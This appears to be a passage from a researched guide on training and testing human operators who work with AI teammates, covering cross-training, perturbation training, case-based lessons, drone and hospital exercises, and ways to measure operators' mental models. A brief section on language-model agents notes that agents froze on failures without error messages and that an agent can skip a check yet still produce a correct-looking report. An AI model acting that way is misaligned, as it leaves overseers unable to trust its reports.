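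The result is still worth taking seriously because the coordination training took the same 70 minutes as the control version and depended mainly on a pilot that shared and requested information 40 seconds sooner. After one practice mission, the pilot returned to its slower timing, but the participants kept the timing they had learned. Johnson and colleagues call this entrainment, meaning that teammates adapt to one another's timing.

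Training with an AI teammate can also make human teamwork worse. In earlier experiments in the same simulator, an AI pilot with limited communication skills appeared to make its human teammates share less information and adapt less well. Operators who train with a slow or silent AI teammate may therefore learn to respond slowly or say little to each other. Instructors can set the AI to speak up early during training, even if it will be quieter in service.

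### Swapping roles

In cross-training, team members learn one another's duties by doing them, which gives a human team a shared understanding of the whole task. When one member is a robot, swapping roles can change both the person and the robot, if the robot learns from it.

Nikolaidis and Shah tested this with 36 people in *Human-robot cross-training*. The person and the robot worked out a shared plan for a joint task by doing their own jobs in one round and swapping in the next. During the swap, the robot could observe how the person wanted its job done. People in the comparison group taught the robot by rewarding its actions, the standard method of reinforcement learning.

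Teams that had swapped roles did significantly better on measures of teamwork, and their members rated the robot's performance and their trust in it higher. MIT News reported that they were also far more likely to say the robot had worked according to their preferences.

The researchers also measured the robot's uncertainty about its partner's next move as entropy, which was much lower after cross-training. If the robot assigns a probability of 25 percent to each of four possible moves, entropy is 2 bits, the highest possible value for four options. If it assigns 85 percent to one move and 5 percent to each of the others, entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, and the robot can begin to prepare for the most likely move.

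The experiment therefore supports cross-training most clearly for an AI that adapts to its partner. Many AI teammates in high-risk work have fixed behaviour, so only the human can learn from swapping roles. That may still be useful. For example, an operator who takes the place of a search aircraft, choosing where to go using only its blurred camera picture and list of unsearched squares, will find out why it ignores a footpath that is obvious to everyone on the ground. Nikolaidis and Shah did not test that kind of learning separately.

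Cross-training is limited because a person cannot take over every AI's job. A radio analyst can sort 20 intercepted messages by the AI's rules and get some idea of its mistakes, but nobody can sort thousands a minute. The operator might then do a small sample of the AI's work and compare the answers with the AI's.

### Planned disruptions

Perturbation training would be a natural way to prepare teams for the equipment failures that coordination training did not help with. The instructor lets the team learn the normal routine, then blocks part of it during a mission, for example by cutting the link between the photographer and the pilot. The team has to find another way to pass on the information. The instructor blocks something else in the next mission, so that the team practises finding new routes instead of memorising one.

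Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen compared perturbation training with cross-training and procedural training in *Training Adaptive Teams* (2010), using teams that controlled a simulated drone from the ground. They concluded that cross-training helps teams adapt, but that training the team's interactions directly, as perturbation training does, can help more.

In an earlier report on the same three methods, *Knowledge Training versus Process Training*, Gorman, Cooke and colleagues (2007) tested three-person teams during training and again eight to eleven weeks later. Teams that had trained with perturbations performed significantly better under high workload, while teams that had followed a rigid procedure did significantly worse in one of the later missions. The later test is more informative than one on the day of the course because an operator may go months between a course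 and a real emergency.

All the teammates in those experiments were human. A human photographer who loses contact with the pilot can suggest a new arrangement, but an AI pilot may have no way to accept messages from someone who does not normally send them. Before using a disruption in training, an instructor should check that the AI can take part in at least one solution. If it can't, the exercise should teach operators to manage without it.

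The National Academies committee suggested another use for perturbation training, preparing teams for an AI that gives wrong answers. It recommended practice with both accurate and inaccurate versions of the AI. Operators who train only with the inaccurate version will overrule the AI constantly, while those who train only with the accurate version will have no practice overruling it. The committee found no research showing when to train teams for variety and when to train them to follow standard procedure.

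Operators who do not yet know how a normal mission goes are unlikely to notice what is abnormal about a disrupted one. Johnson and colleagues gave their teams a failure-free mission first, and training courses can do the same.

### Practice on selected cases

A radiologist who works with an AI has to decide, for each scan, whether to rely on its answer. Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a method for teaching people to make this decision. MIT News describes the method step by step in *When should someone trust an AI assistant’s predictions?*

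An algorithm estimates the learner's strengths and biases from decisions made without AI. It combines this with what the developers know about the AI's performance to pick cases where the learner should rely on the AI and similar cases where the learner should not. The learner attempts a case and can click a button to let the AI answer, without seeing its answer first. Then the learner sees the correct answer and an explanation of the AI's choice that highlights the words the AI used.

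The learner then sees two contrasting cases. If the first question was about plants, the AI might fail on a question about fruit and succeed on one about geology. The learner writes a rule to consult later, such as that the AI is bad at questions about flowers. Writing the rule makes the learner commit to a mental model that an instructor can read and correct.

The researchers tested the method on questions about written passages. One group went through all the steps, another skipped the contrasting cases, and a third received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding.

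| Participants | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Taught, wrote accurate rules | 63% |
| Not taught, could see the AI's answers | 57% |
| Taught, wrote inaccurate rules | 54% |

Overall, the taught participants did about as well as those who could see the AI's answers. Mozannar considers this a success because it suggests that people could predict the AI's answers well enough not to need to see them. But more than half of the taught participants did not write accurate rules, and they did slightly worse than people who had had no lesson.

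The nine-point gap between people who wrote accurate rules and those who wrote inaccurate ones does not measure the effect of an accurate rule, because the first group may have read more carefully and might have scored higher anyway. Every group also either had the lessons or saw the AI's answers, so the experiment cannot show how much better the lessons were than having neither.

Even participants with accurate rules did not always follow them, and the researchers could not explain why. An instructor should therefore still watch how an operator handles the next case, even if the operator has written down a correct rule. It takes practice to remember a rule when it contradicts one's own first guess.

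Selected cases suit work where the organisation has a record of past decisions and knows which ones the AI got wrong. They are harder to prepare for a new system or for rare emergencies. A case on a screen also does not include a colleague who has the missing information, or a drone that keeps flying while the operator thinks.

### Training in air forces and hospitals

Militaries are starting to train with AI teammates before these enter regular service. In October 2026, a US Air Force F-22 pilot gave high-level directions to an uncrewed FQ-44 jet in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). The FQ-44 is one of two Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the Air Force is testing and plans to bring into service around the end of the decade.

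*Responsible (use of) AI* (Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues, 2023), from the Air Force Research Laboratory, recommends that researchers develop best practices for training people and AI together, with the goal of a shared mental model. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall argued in July 2026 that operators need to build a basis for trust over time through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

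Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, wants pilots to do their trial and error in simulators before anyone risks a life. According to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026), he thinks the simulator should be a seamless extension of the operating environment, unlike the separate and often laggy ones of the past. Lag affects operators' mental models because they learn timing as well as rules. A pilot used to a simulated drone that responds late may repeat an order that the real one is already carrying out.

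Cropsey also warned that "we risk drowning people in the data". This complicates the lesson from Johnson and colleagues, whose teams benefited when one pilot shared information sooner. Planners have suggested between three and eight drones for each crewed fighter. If eight drones each send a message every 20 seconds, the fighter pilot receives one every 2.5 seconds. Practice with one drone will not show whether a pilot can manage eight. Training also has to include deciding which messages the drones should not send.

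Four uncrewed jets of the two types flew from Nevada to Florida in December 2026 for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations of the unit preparing them for service, said that small steps like this produce "intangibles like trust in the CCA" (quoted in Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). He expects what they learn about these intangibles to be as valuable as finding out whether the radio works.

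Reported trust may be a poor measure of an exercise's success, although Kendall and Bartlett both treat trust as something that exercises should build. Johnson and colleagues found that the teams that reported the most trust were not the ones that overcame the most failures. Organisers will learn more from an exercise if they plan some failures and record how often pilots notice them, how long pilots take to respond and how often pilots interrupt a drone that is doing the right thing.

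Hospitals have decades of experience with simulated emergencies, in which a team treats a mannequin or an actor and then discusses what happened. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* (Shaikh and Eppich, 2026) argues that these simulations should include the AI as a member of the team. Until now, educators have mostly used AI to write scenarios or analyse performance.

Their proposal would change each stage of a simulation. Before it starts, the instructor explains the AI's role, what it covers and its known limitations. During the simulation, the AI makes deliberate errors so that clinicians can practise overriding it without harming a patient. Afterwards, the team members discuss how they responded to the errors and whether they used or ignored the AI's contributions.

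Shaikh and Eppich argue that the simulated AI should have the same delays, faults and ways of expressing uncertainty as the real one. Clinicians who train with an idealised, cooperative version would expect a better teammate than they will get, just as Beggiato and Krems's drivers expected too much of cruise control after being given an idealised description of it.

They also want clinicians to learn to ask. People in teams with AI tend to keep exchanges short and on task, and an AI may have information that nobody sees because nobody asks for it. Under the anticipation ratio, more questions from a clinician would count as a sign of worse teamwork. Instructors should interpret the ratio according to what the AI does unprompted. If the AI volunteers what it knows, many questions suggest that people are not paying attention, but if it answers only when asked, the problem is too few questions.

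Shaikh and Eppich acknowledge gaps in their proposal. The standard checklists for assessing teamwork in operating theatres do not cover whether a clinician was right to override an AI. Instructors are not yet trained to lead discussions of such decisions. Shaikh and Eppich also call for studies that follow trainees into clinical practice, because no one knows whether skills learned with a simulated AI carry over to the ward.

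### A specimen half-day session

The session below is for the crew of the imaginary aircraft that searches for missing hikers. The crew is a coordinator, who directs the aircraft, and the leader of a team on foot. Both have already read the specimen page about the aircraft. The session combines methods that researchers have tested separately but not together.

By the end, the crew should be able to do four things without help:

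- send the aircraft to open ground and the walkers to the woods;
- notice within a minute that the aircraft is doing something other than what they ordered;
- pass on information before a teammate has to ask for it;
- leave the aircraft alone when it behaves oddly but correctly.

| Time | Activity | What the instructor does |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Briefing (15 min) | Explains the aircraft's role and limits, and has each person write down three predictions about it |
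| 0:15 | Guided mission (40 min) | Talks the crew through a normal search and sets the aircraft to share information early |
| 0:55 | Selected cases (25 min) | Shows past alarms and "area clear" reports in contrasting pairs, and collects the crew's written rules |
| 1:20 | Role swap (20 min) | Gives the coordinator only the aircraft's camera picture and has them choose where it would go next |
| 1:40 | Break (10 min) | |
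| 1:50 | First disrupted mission (40 min) | Injects two failures |
| 2:30 | Debrief (20 min) | Asks the questions below |
| 2:50 | Second disrupted mission (40 min) | Injects two different failures and one harmless surprise |
| 3:30 | Debrief (30 min) | Asks the questions again and compares the answers with the written predictions and rules |

The instructor gives the crew no warning of the failures and allows seven minutes for each.

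| Mission | What happens | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| First | The aircraft confirms an order to search north of a stream, then searches south of it | Compare its track with the order, and resend the order as map squares |
| First | The radio link drops | Keep other aircraft out of the area until it has finished its last five minutes of searching and flown home |
| Second | It starts circling | Order it home and mark its last three squares as unsearched |
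| Second | The coordinator's messages no longer reach the team on foot, but the aircraft's do | Relay the messages through the aircraft |
| Second | It turns for home with 25 percent of its battery left, earlier than crews remember from the previous version | Let it go, and plan the search around its absence |

The wrong turn at the stream and the circling both test whether operators watch what the aircraft does as well as what it reports. When messages fail, the crew has to find a way to send them that they have never used, so the instructor should confirm beforehand that the aircraft can relay messages. The early return is correct behaviour, so it shows whether the session has made the crew suspicious of everything.

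Questions about a particular moment work better in the debrief than general ones about how the mission went:

- What did you expect the aircraft to do just before it surprised you?
- What did you see first that made you doubt it, and how long did you wait before acting?
- What did you know that your teammate needed, and when did you pass it on?
- Did you overrule the aircraft at any point when it was right?
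- Which of your written rules did you break, and why?

The last question is based on the unexplained finding that people with accurate rules did not always follow them. The crew should rewrite a rule they broke because it was wrong, but if they forgot a correct rule under pressure, they need to practise it on another mission more than they need to have it explained again.

The instructor can tell during the session if the training is going badly. A crew that overcomes both failures in the first mission and neither in the second has probably learned the solutions to those two failures without learning to watch for problems, and needs more varied disruptions. If the coordinator orders the aircraft back to work when it turns for home, the crew has had too much practice with failures and too little with ordinary flying. If one person spots every problem while the other waits for instructions,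 the two should swap seats before the next mission.

Some problems with the training appear only later. If crew members rate the aircraft as more trustworthy after every course but still take as long as ever to notice its mistakes, the course is making them more comfortable but not more skilled, and the instructor should replace some of the explanation with practice. If crews report that the aircraft did things on their first real searches that it never did in the simulator, the simulator is at fault, and its developers should correct it before the next crew trains on it.

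## Learning from unguided use

Many operators get no training course, and those who take one keep learning on the job after it ends. Unguided use shows them how the AI usually behaves, on the real system and at no extra cost, but it is much less reliable for learning where the AI fails.

### Why limits stay hidden

If an aircraft that searches for missing hikers loses its position on one mission in 50, a crew that has flown 20 missions has a 67 percent chance of never having seen this happen. A crew that has flown *n* missions without a particular failure can be 95 percent sure only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 3 in 100 after 100 missions.

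A single correct answer is weak evidence of an AI's reliability. Suppose an operator is unsure whether an AI is right 95 percent of the time or only 85 percent. A correct answer is 0.95/0.85 = 1.12 times as likely from the better system, while a wrong answer is 0.15/0.05 = 3 times as likely from the worse one. It takes about ten correct answers to offset one wrong answer.

Careful operators also miss evidence about how the AI behaves. A driver who brakes as soon as a motorcycle appears never finds out whether the car would have braked by itself, but braking is the right choice because waiting could injure the motorcyclist. Operators on a live mission are also busy, and seldom have anyone with them who can explain a result. Even in a game, some participants who had received no practice with the AI aircraft from Bowers and colleagues refused to try its Auto mode once points were at stake.

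### Six months with a new car

*How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (Carney, Gaspar and colleagues, 2022) followed 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. They received no training. Six times in six months, they answered eight questions about what the system does and 15 about its limits, and rated their confidence in their answers. Thirty-seven finished the study. The table shows average scores in percent.

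| | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system does | 89.5 | 90.2 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Its limits | 57.5 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Confidence | 70.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 | 84.1 |

From the start, the drivers knew what the system does. Their knowledge of its limits rose by eight points, nearly all in the first month, though the rise could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Their confidence rose by almost 14 points and was still rising at the end, five months after their knowledge had mostly stopped improving. Some had owned the car for weeks before the first test, so the study probably missed part of their early learning.

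The averages conceal a split. Carney and colleagues sorted the drivers into four groups by their knowledge and confidence on the last test.

| Group on the last test | Drivers | Final score | Change in score | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, confident | 10 | 90.5 | +15.2 | +19.2 |
| High score, less confident | 8 | 87.5 | +25.0 | +2.8 |
| Low score, confident | 12 | 67.0 | −3.6 | +18.5 |
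| Low score, less confident | 7 | 51.6 | −11.2 | +8.9 |

About half the drivers learned nothing measurable in six months. Twelve of them still gained almost as much confidence as the best group, so a supervisor who judged by confidence would have rated them among the best prepared. Sorting the drivers into groups by test score exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a driver who guessed well on the last test was placed in a high-scoring group and also showed a gain.

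At the end, 27 of the drivers used adaptive cruise control in a simulator, in situations the system could not handle. Carney and colleagues compared them with two groups from the AAA Foundation's earlier experiment, one with strong mental models after thorough training and one with weak models and almost no training. The new owners' knowledge fell between the two.

| Situation | How quickly the new owners reacted |
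|---|---|
| The car ahead drifts towards the shoulder and the system loses track of it | As fast as the trained drivers, and faster than the untrained ones |
| The system does not detect a slow motorcycle | Slower than the trained drivers |
| The car ahead changes lanes and reveals a work zone | Not significantly different from either group |

*Longer-term exposure vs training* (Carney, Gaspar and Horrey, 2022), the journal version of the study, concludes that owners improved, but not to the level of people who had received "a short but extensive introduction". The comparison is probably biased towards training, because the researchers formed the strong group by screening people as well as teaching them. Knowledge predicted reaction time only when the researchers pooled all three groups, not among the 27 owners alone.

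### Meeting rare cases early

Drivers might learn faster if someone exposed them to rare situations. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS*, Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16 people who were new to adaptive cruise control. Each drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. Some met only routine difficulties, such as slow vehicles ahead. The others also met rare ones, such as a car ahead that straddled two lanes. After each drive, all the participants rated 54 true or false statements about the system.

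Both groups improved with every session. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, reports that drivers who had met only routine cases needed four sessions to reach the level that drivers who had met rare cases reached after one. The rare cases also raised drivers' workload and lowered their trust. Lower trust may have been an improvement, since these drivers had seen more of what the system could not do.

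The study had only sixteen participants, and one group may have been quicker learners from the start. That group had also just seen more of the limitations the survey asked about. Still, the result agrees with the six-month study, in which drivers learned little more from ordinary driving after the first month. The situations drivers encountered seem to matter more than how long they drove.

Pradhan and colleagues do not recommend that drivers look for a system's limits on the road. A system at its limit often requires a quick and decisive response, and the situations drivers encounter vary widely.

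### Why cruise control is only a partial stand-in

Adaptive cruise control only holds a set speed and following distance, and a driver feels at once when it does this badly. An AI teammate chooses among several tasks, often out of the operator's sight, and its mistakes may be discovered hours later or never. Researchers could stage the main limits of cruise control in a simulator because engineers know what they are. For a system that learned its behaviour from data, there may be no complete list of limits to stage.

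All this suggests that six months of unguided use would teach operators less about an AI teammate than it taught drivers about their cars. But professional teams can discuss each mission afterwards, while car owners usually learn alone.

### First impressions

In unguided use, chance decides whether an operator first sees the AI do well or badly. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested whether this matters. In their study, 110 students used an AI tool that searched cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules. Some rules involved things the tool recognised well, such as carrots, and others things it recognised badly, such as pineapples. Everyone checked the same rules, but about half of the students started with rules the tool handled well and the rest with rules it handled badly.

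Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes, apparently because they relied on the tool too much. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated the tool at the things it did well. Some students in each group could also see explanations of the tool's answers. The explanations made them more confident in predicting its output, but their predictions were right about 60 percent of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

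First impressions of a system may affect professionals' trust more than beginners'. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) found that people who knew the subject trusted a system significantly less if they had met its errors first. People new to the subject adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system.

Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, found much weaker effects in two experiments with 713 people. Participants looked at blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and either accepted the box or moved it. In the first experiment the AI was right 60 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent during the session for some participants and fell from 80 to 40 percent for others. The two groups did equally well and trusted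 the AI about equally. The only clear effect of first impressions was that people who saw many errors early were slightly less willing to accept wrong boxes in difficult pictures.

Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Pesenti and colleagues' participants had to look at every box and could judge each one by eye. The students with the cooking videos decided how much to check, and could easily overlook videos that the tool had wrongly left out. First impressions probably matter most where operators choose how closely to check the AI, as they do in much high-risk work.

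Nourani and colleagues suggest that designers should guide early experience by showing mostly the AI's strengths, with occasional errors and an explanation of why each happened.

### Probing an AI's competence

Some people deliberately test a new partner. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players teamed up with an AI without being told how strong it was. On every turn, one partner named a type of piece and the other chose a move with it, and the human decided who took which role.

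Some players tested the AI on turns with an obvious move. One let it name the piece to see whether it would rescue one that was under threat. This test was easy to run and judge because the player already knew the right answer. Only a failure would have been informative, since an AI that saves a threatened knight may still plan badly. Harder tests reveal more about an AI's limits, but failing them does more harm, which is a reason to run them during practice.

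Other players learned by accident. One said they changed strategy after an early move in which the AI lost a knight, and from then on tried to leave it as few choices as possible. Two players were confused by its mixture of good and bad moves. One decided that it was playing badly on purpose, and the other that it could choose well but sometimes chose not to. In fact, the program imitates human players of intermediate strength, including their mistakes. These accounts come from interviews with club players aged 18 to 29, and the study did not test whether those who probed the AI understood it better.

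### Beliefs carried from one task to another

Operators carry their opinion of an AI from one job to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks. The assistant was right 30 percent of the time when checking grammar, 60 percent when planning trips and 90 percent when answering questions about pictures. After each of the ten rounds per task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

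Participants who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Two operators whose ratings differ by 30 points after one task would therefore differ by about 10 points before seeing the AI attempt the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational, which is too strict. The same developer built the whole system, so its quality on one task is some evidence of its quality on another. The carry-over misled people in this study because the researchers set the three accuracy levels independently. Operators need to know that an AI's record on one job is weak evidence about the next.

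Participants also learned slowly within each task. A perfectly rational person would change their estimate after each answer by

(outcome − estimate) / (*n* + 1),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *n* is the number of earlier answers that the estimate is worth. Someone who estimates 80 percent as firmly as if they had seen ten answers should drop to 72.7 percent after one mistake. Participants moved about half as far as they should have, which in this example means to 76.4 percent. They had the right answer in front of them every time, and operators who find out only occasionally whether the AI was right will probably be slower still.

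### Language-model agents

AI agents based on language models are harder to learn from, because one instruction can set off dozens of steps and the user may look only at the result. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. In 20-minute sessions, they had an agent plan a holiday, make slides or work out how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

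Participants were generally impressed, but they based their understanding of the agents on the results. Some typed only the first step of a job, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. When the agent Operator asked one person to take over the browser and sign in to a website, the person thought it was asking them to make the slides.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one technical failure, such as a website blocking Operator as a suspected robot. The agent usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not notice that anything had gone wrong. Others blamed their own ignorance or the security settings on their computers. People who learn only from outcomes draw the wrong lesson when they mistake the agent's failure for their own.

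Operator has since become part of another OpenAI product, ChatGPT Agent. Newer agents probably stall less on errands like these, so new users have fewer failures to learn from. A team about to adopt an agent could first have it redo a finished job on a copy of the files, then compare its result with the known one and review the steps it took, since an agent can skip a check and still produce a correct report.

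### Exploration as a planned activity

An organisation can keep the benefits of unguided use and remove much of the danger by setting aside time for it. The example is again the imaginary aircraft that searches for missing hikers, whose crew has already read the specimen page and had some training.

The crew needs a place where mistakes do no harm, such as a simulator with the current software or an empty training area with volunteers hidden at known spots. Nobody grades the session. A colleague watches for real danger, and only that colleague may stop the aircraft, so the crew sees how each situation ends instead of taking over halfway. A simulator is a poor place to learn about snow or smoke if the developers never tested the aircraft in them, because the simulated aircraft's behaviour in those conditions reflects only what the developers assumed.

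Without a list of things to try, operators tend to stick to what they already do. A good list focuses on the limits of documented behaviour and on combinations the documentation does not cover.

| Situation to provoke | Question the crew answers first, in writing |
|---|---|
| A volunteer lies just inside the edge of a wood | Will it find them as on open ground, or miss them as in woodland? |
| The crew gives the Hold command and leaves it in force until the battery falls to 25 percent | Will it turn for home or keep holding? |
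| The radio link drops during a Hold | Will it stay, or search for five minutes and then leave? |
| Two volunteers sit close together | Will it report one person or two? |
| The crew orders it to a distant square while a nearer one is unsearched | Will it search the nearer one on the way? |

The crew should try each situation several times. A failure that occurs one time in three has a 70 percent chance of appearing at least once in three tries and a 91 percent chance in six. Mixing situations the aircraft handles well with those it handles badly makes a lopsided first impression less likely.

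During exploration and later on real missions, the crew keeps a log of surprises, including those where the aircraft turned out to be right.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and conditions | Software 4.2, dusk, light rain, edge of a wood |
| What we expected | It would search the nearest unsearched square |
| What it did | Flew past that square to the next one |
| Possible causes | It had already marked the square as searched, or it had lost its position |
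| How to find out | Repeat in the simulator and check the square's status first |

Crews should write down what the aircraft did before they guess why, and list more than one possible cause. Otherwise they may settle on a motive and stop looking for other explanations, like the chess player who suspected sabotage.

Crews should share their logs. If a failure occurs on one mission in 50, a crew that flies five missions has a 10 percent chance of seeing it, but there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of ten such crews will.

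Supervisors can often tell when an operator has stopped exploring too early. The operator's log may stay empty even though the missions have moved to new terrain. The operator may use the same two commands every day and be unable to say what the others do, or always take over at the same moment and never see what the aircraft would have done next. Some operators also make firm claims about conditions they have never flown in, such as "it's fine in fog". The supervisor can pick the untried command or condition, ask the operator to predict in writing what the aircraft will do, and book half an hour in the simulator to test it. Operators who have become more confident since their last session without adding anything to the log should go first.

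## Testing whether an operator's mental model is accurate

Supervisors often judge whether operators are ready by asking how confident they feel, how much they liked the training or how far they trust the AI teammate. Operators can answer these questions honestly without knowing when the AI will fail. Twelve of the car owners Carney and colleagues studied became much more confident without learning anything measurable. In a study by Rismani and colleagues, people who were given an explanation of a writing assistant found it easier to use but accepted more of its mistakes. A trust rating of six out of seven may be right for one AI and far too high for another, and it doesn't show when the operator would stop trusting the AI.

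Self-reports carry some information. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* cites evidence that members of human teams who believe they understand each other tend to perform better together. Confidence ratings are also useful when the tester collects one for each answer. An operator who is 90 percent sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and the tester can see which four answers to work on.

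Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that researchers' methods for studying mental models depended more on the type of AI and the habits of their field than on any theory of what a mental model is. Some studies tested what people understood about one system, while others collected their ideas about AI in general. A supervisor needs to test understanding of the specific system, because an operator may correctly believe that AI does worse in bad weather and still not know what a particular aircraft does in fog. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing a method more deliberately.

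### Predicting the AI's next action

According to Andrews and colleagues, most researchers agree that the best way to measure a mental model is by the expectations it produces. The simplest test is therefore to show the operator a situation, ask what the AI will do next, and compare the answer with what the AI does in a simulator. The test is quick and objective, and it uses the skill the operator needs on a mission.

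The tester has to choose situations in which an accurate mental model and a common wrong one lead to different predictions. For example, a pilot who thinks the AI aircraft always heads for the nearest site will pass any test set on a quiet day, when it does go there. Asking operators to explain each answer also catches those who are right by luck.

A tester can measure only what they think to ask about, so they may miss an operator's unusual beliefs. Questions can also change the operator's mental model. In an example from Andrews and colleagues, a person who is asked "how fast can the car accelerate?" may conclude that acceleration matters. Testers should therefore hold back some situations for later tests.

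### Estimating how often the AI succeeds

If an AI does not always act the same way in the same situation, the tester can ask for a number instead, such as how many cases out of 100 the AI will get right in each condition. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, by Markelle Kelly and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, reports a version of this method with 203 online workers. Each worker answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, which was either a language model or a person who had taken the quiz earlier. The models and people were matched for accuracy on each topic.

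Workers who never saw the true scores expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. The two-thirds of workers who saw the true scores after each set adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. At the end, they still rated the stronger AI about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the AI's overall average, so they underrated it where it was strong and overrated it where it was weak. A tester who asked only for an overall success rate would miss these topic-level errors.

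An estimate of 5 out of 12 is ambiguous, because the worker may think that the AI is poor or that the questions are hard. To separate the two, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability *a* and each set of questions a difficulty *d*. In the simplest version, the chance of answering a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)).

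The chance of a correct answer is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty, 73 percent (about 9 questions out of 12) when ability is one unit higher, and 27 percent (about 3 out of 12) when it is one unit lower. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit many people's scores. Kelly and colleagues used the workers' estimates in place of real scores, so *a* became the ability a worker believed the AI had, and *d* became how difficult the worker believed the questions were for it.

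They then checked which version of the model best predicted estimates they had left out of the calculation. A version that treated all 13 possible scores as equally likely gave the actual estimate a probability of 7.7 percent. A version that assumed workers credited the AI with a single general ability gave it about 16 percent, and one that assumed a separate ability for each topic gave it about 18 percent. Workers therefore distinguished between topics, though accounting for this improved the predictions only slightly.

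The model also showed that workers rated a strong human teammate's chance of answering a question about cities correctly 16 points above their own, and an equally strong AI's chance 27 points above. Operators deciding whether to take over from an AI have to compare its chance of being right with their own, so a test should also have them estimate how often they would be right alone.

Item response theory needs many people and many questions, so it suits a developer studying hundreds of operators. A supervisor with one crew can compare the operators' estimates with the AI's tested success rates, if those rates come from enough tests. If the AI got 12 out of 20 test cases right, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent, so an operator shouldn't fail for giving an estimate 15 points away from 60 percent.

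### Why an average can hide the danger

In the earlier example of an AI that identifies vehicles from the air, the operator is right 80 percent of the time in every condition. Suppose the AI is right 85 percent of the time at dusk, and the operator makes these predictions about it.

| Condition | Predicted | True | Error | Cost of acting on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 95% | 0 | None |
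| Clutter | 90% | 60% | +30 | Relies on the AI and makes 20 more mistakes per 100 cases |
| Dusk | 80% | 85% | −5 | Sees no difference between the AI and working alone, and makes at most 5 more mistakes per 100 cases |

The average size of the error is (0 + 30 + 5) / 3, or about 12 points. The average bias is (0 + 30 − 5) / 3, or about 8 points too high. Judging by these averages, the operator seems slightly too optimistic, but nearly all the danger is in clutter.

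A second operator predicts 85, 45 and 95 percent. The errors are −10, −15 and +10, so their average size is again about 12 points. But this operator correctly expects to beat the AI in clutter and to do worse than it in the other two conditions, and so makes the best choice each time. Weighting the errors by how often each condition occurs would make the comparison even more misleading. If 60 percent of cases are clear, 10 percent cluttered and 30 percent at dusk, the weighted error is 4.5 points for the first operator and 10.5 for the second, even though the first operator is more dangerous.

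### Concept maps and similarity ratings

A concept map shows which ideas an operator connects. The operator can draw the map, or rate how closely each pair of ideas is related so that a computer method called Pathfinder can build it. Pathfinder drops the direct link between two ideas if a route through other ideas is shorter. For example, the coordinator of an aircraft searching for missing hikers might put "circling" at a distance of 1 from "lost position", "lost position" at 1 from "order home", and "circling" at 3 from "order home". The route from "circling" to "order home" through "lost position" is only 2, so Pathfinder drops the direct link. The map then shows that the coordinator connects circling with the order home through lost position, the cause of the circling.

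Testers can compare two teammates' maps by counting the links they share. If each map has ten links and six appear in both, the maps share 6 of 14 distinct links, or 43 percent. To measure accuracy, testers can compare each map with an expert's. Members of a specialised team should not all know the same things, so testers can also score each person separately on their own role and on their teammates' roles. Andrews and colleagues describe research by the psychologist Nancy Cooke in which teams often learned more about each other's roles over time, and those that did performed better.

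Maps can reveal connections that testers might not have thought to ask about, but they take time. Lim and Klein's soldiers each made 182 ratings. A link shows that an operator relates two ideas but not how. An operator who connects the Hold command with battery life may think that holding saves power or that it uses power. Most AI teammates cannot rate pairs of ideas, so the method works better for comparing two human crew members than for comparing an operator with the AI.

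### Interviews

Interviews are the best way to find beliefs that the tester did not expect. Norman learned from a user's explanation why people pressed the clear key so often. A tester can ask every operator the same questions to make the answers comparable, or follow up on whatever seems odd. Sanchez and colleagues also list thinking aloud during the task and teach-back, in which the operator explains the system to someone else.

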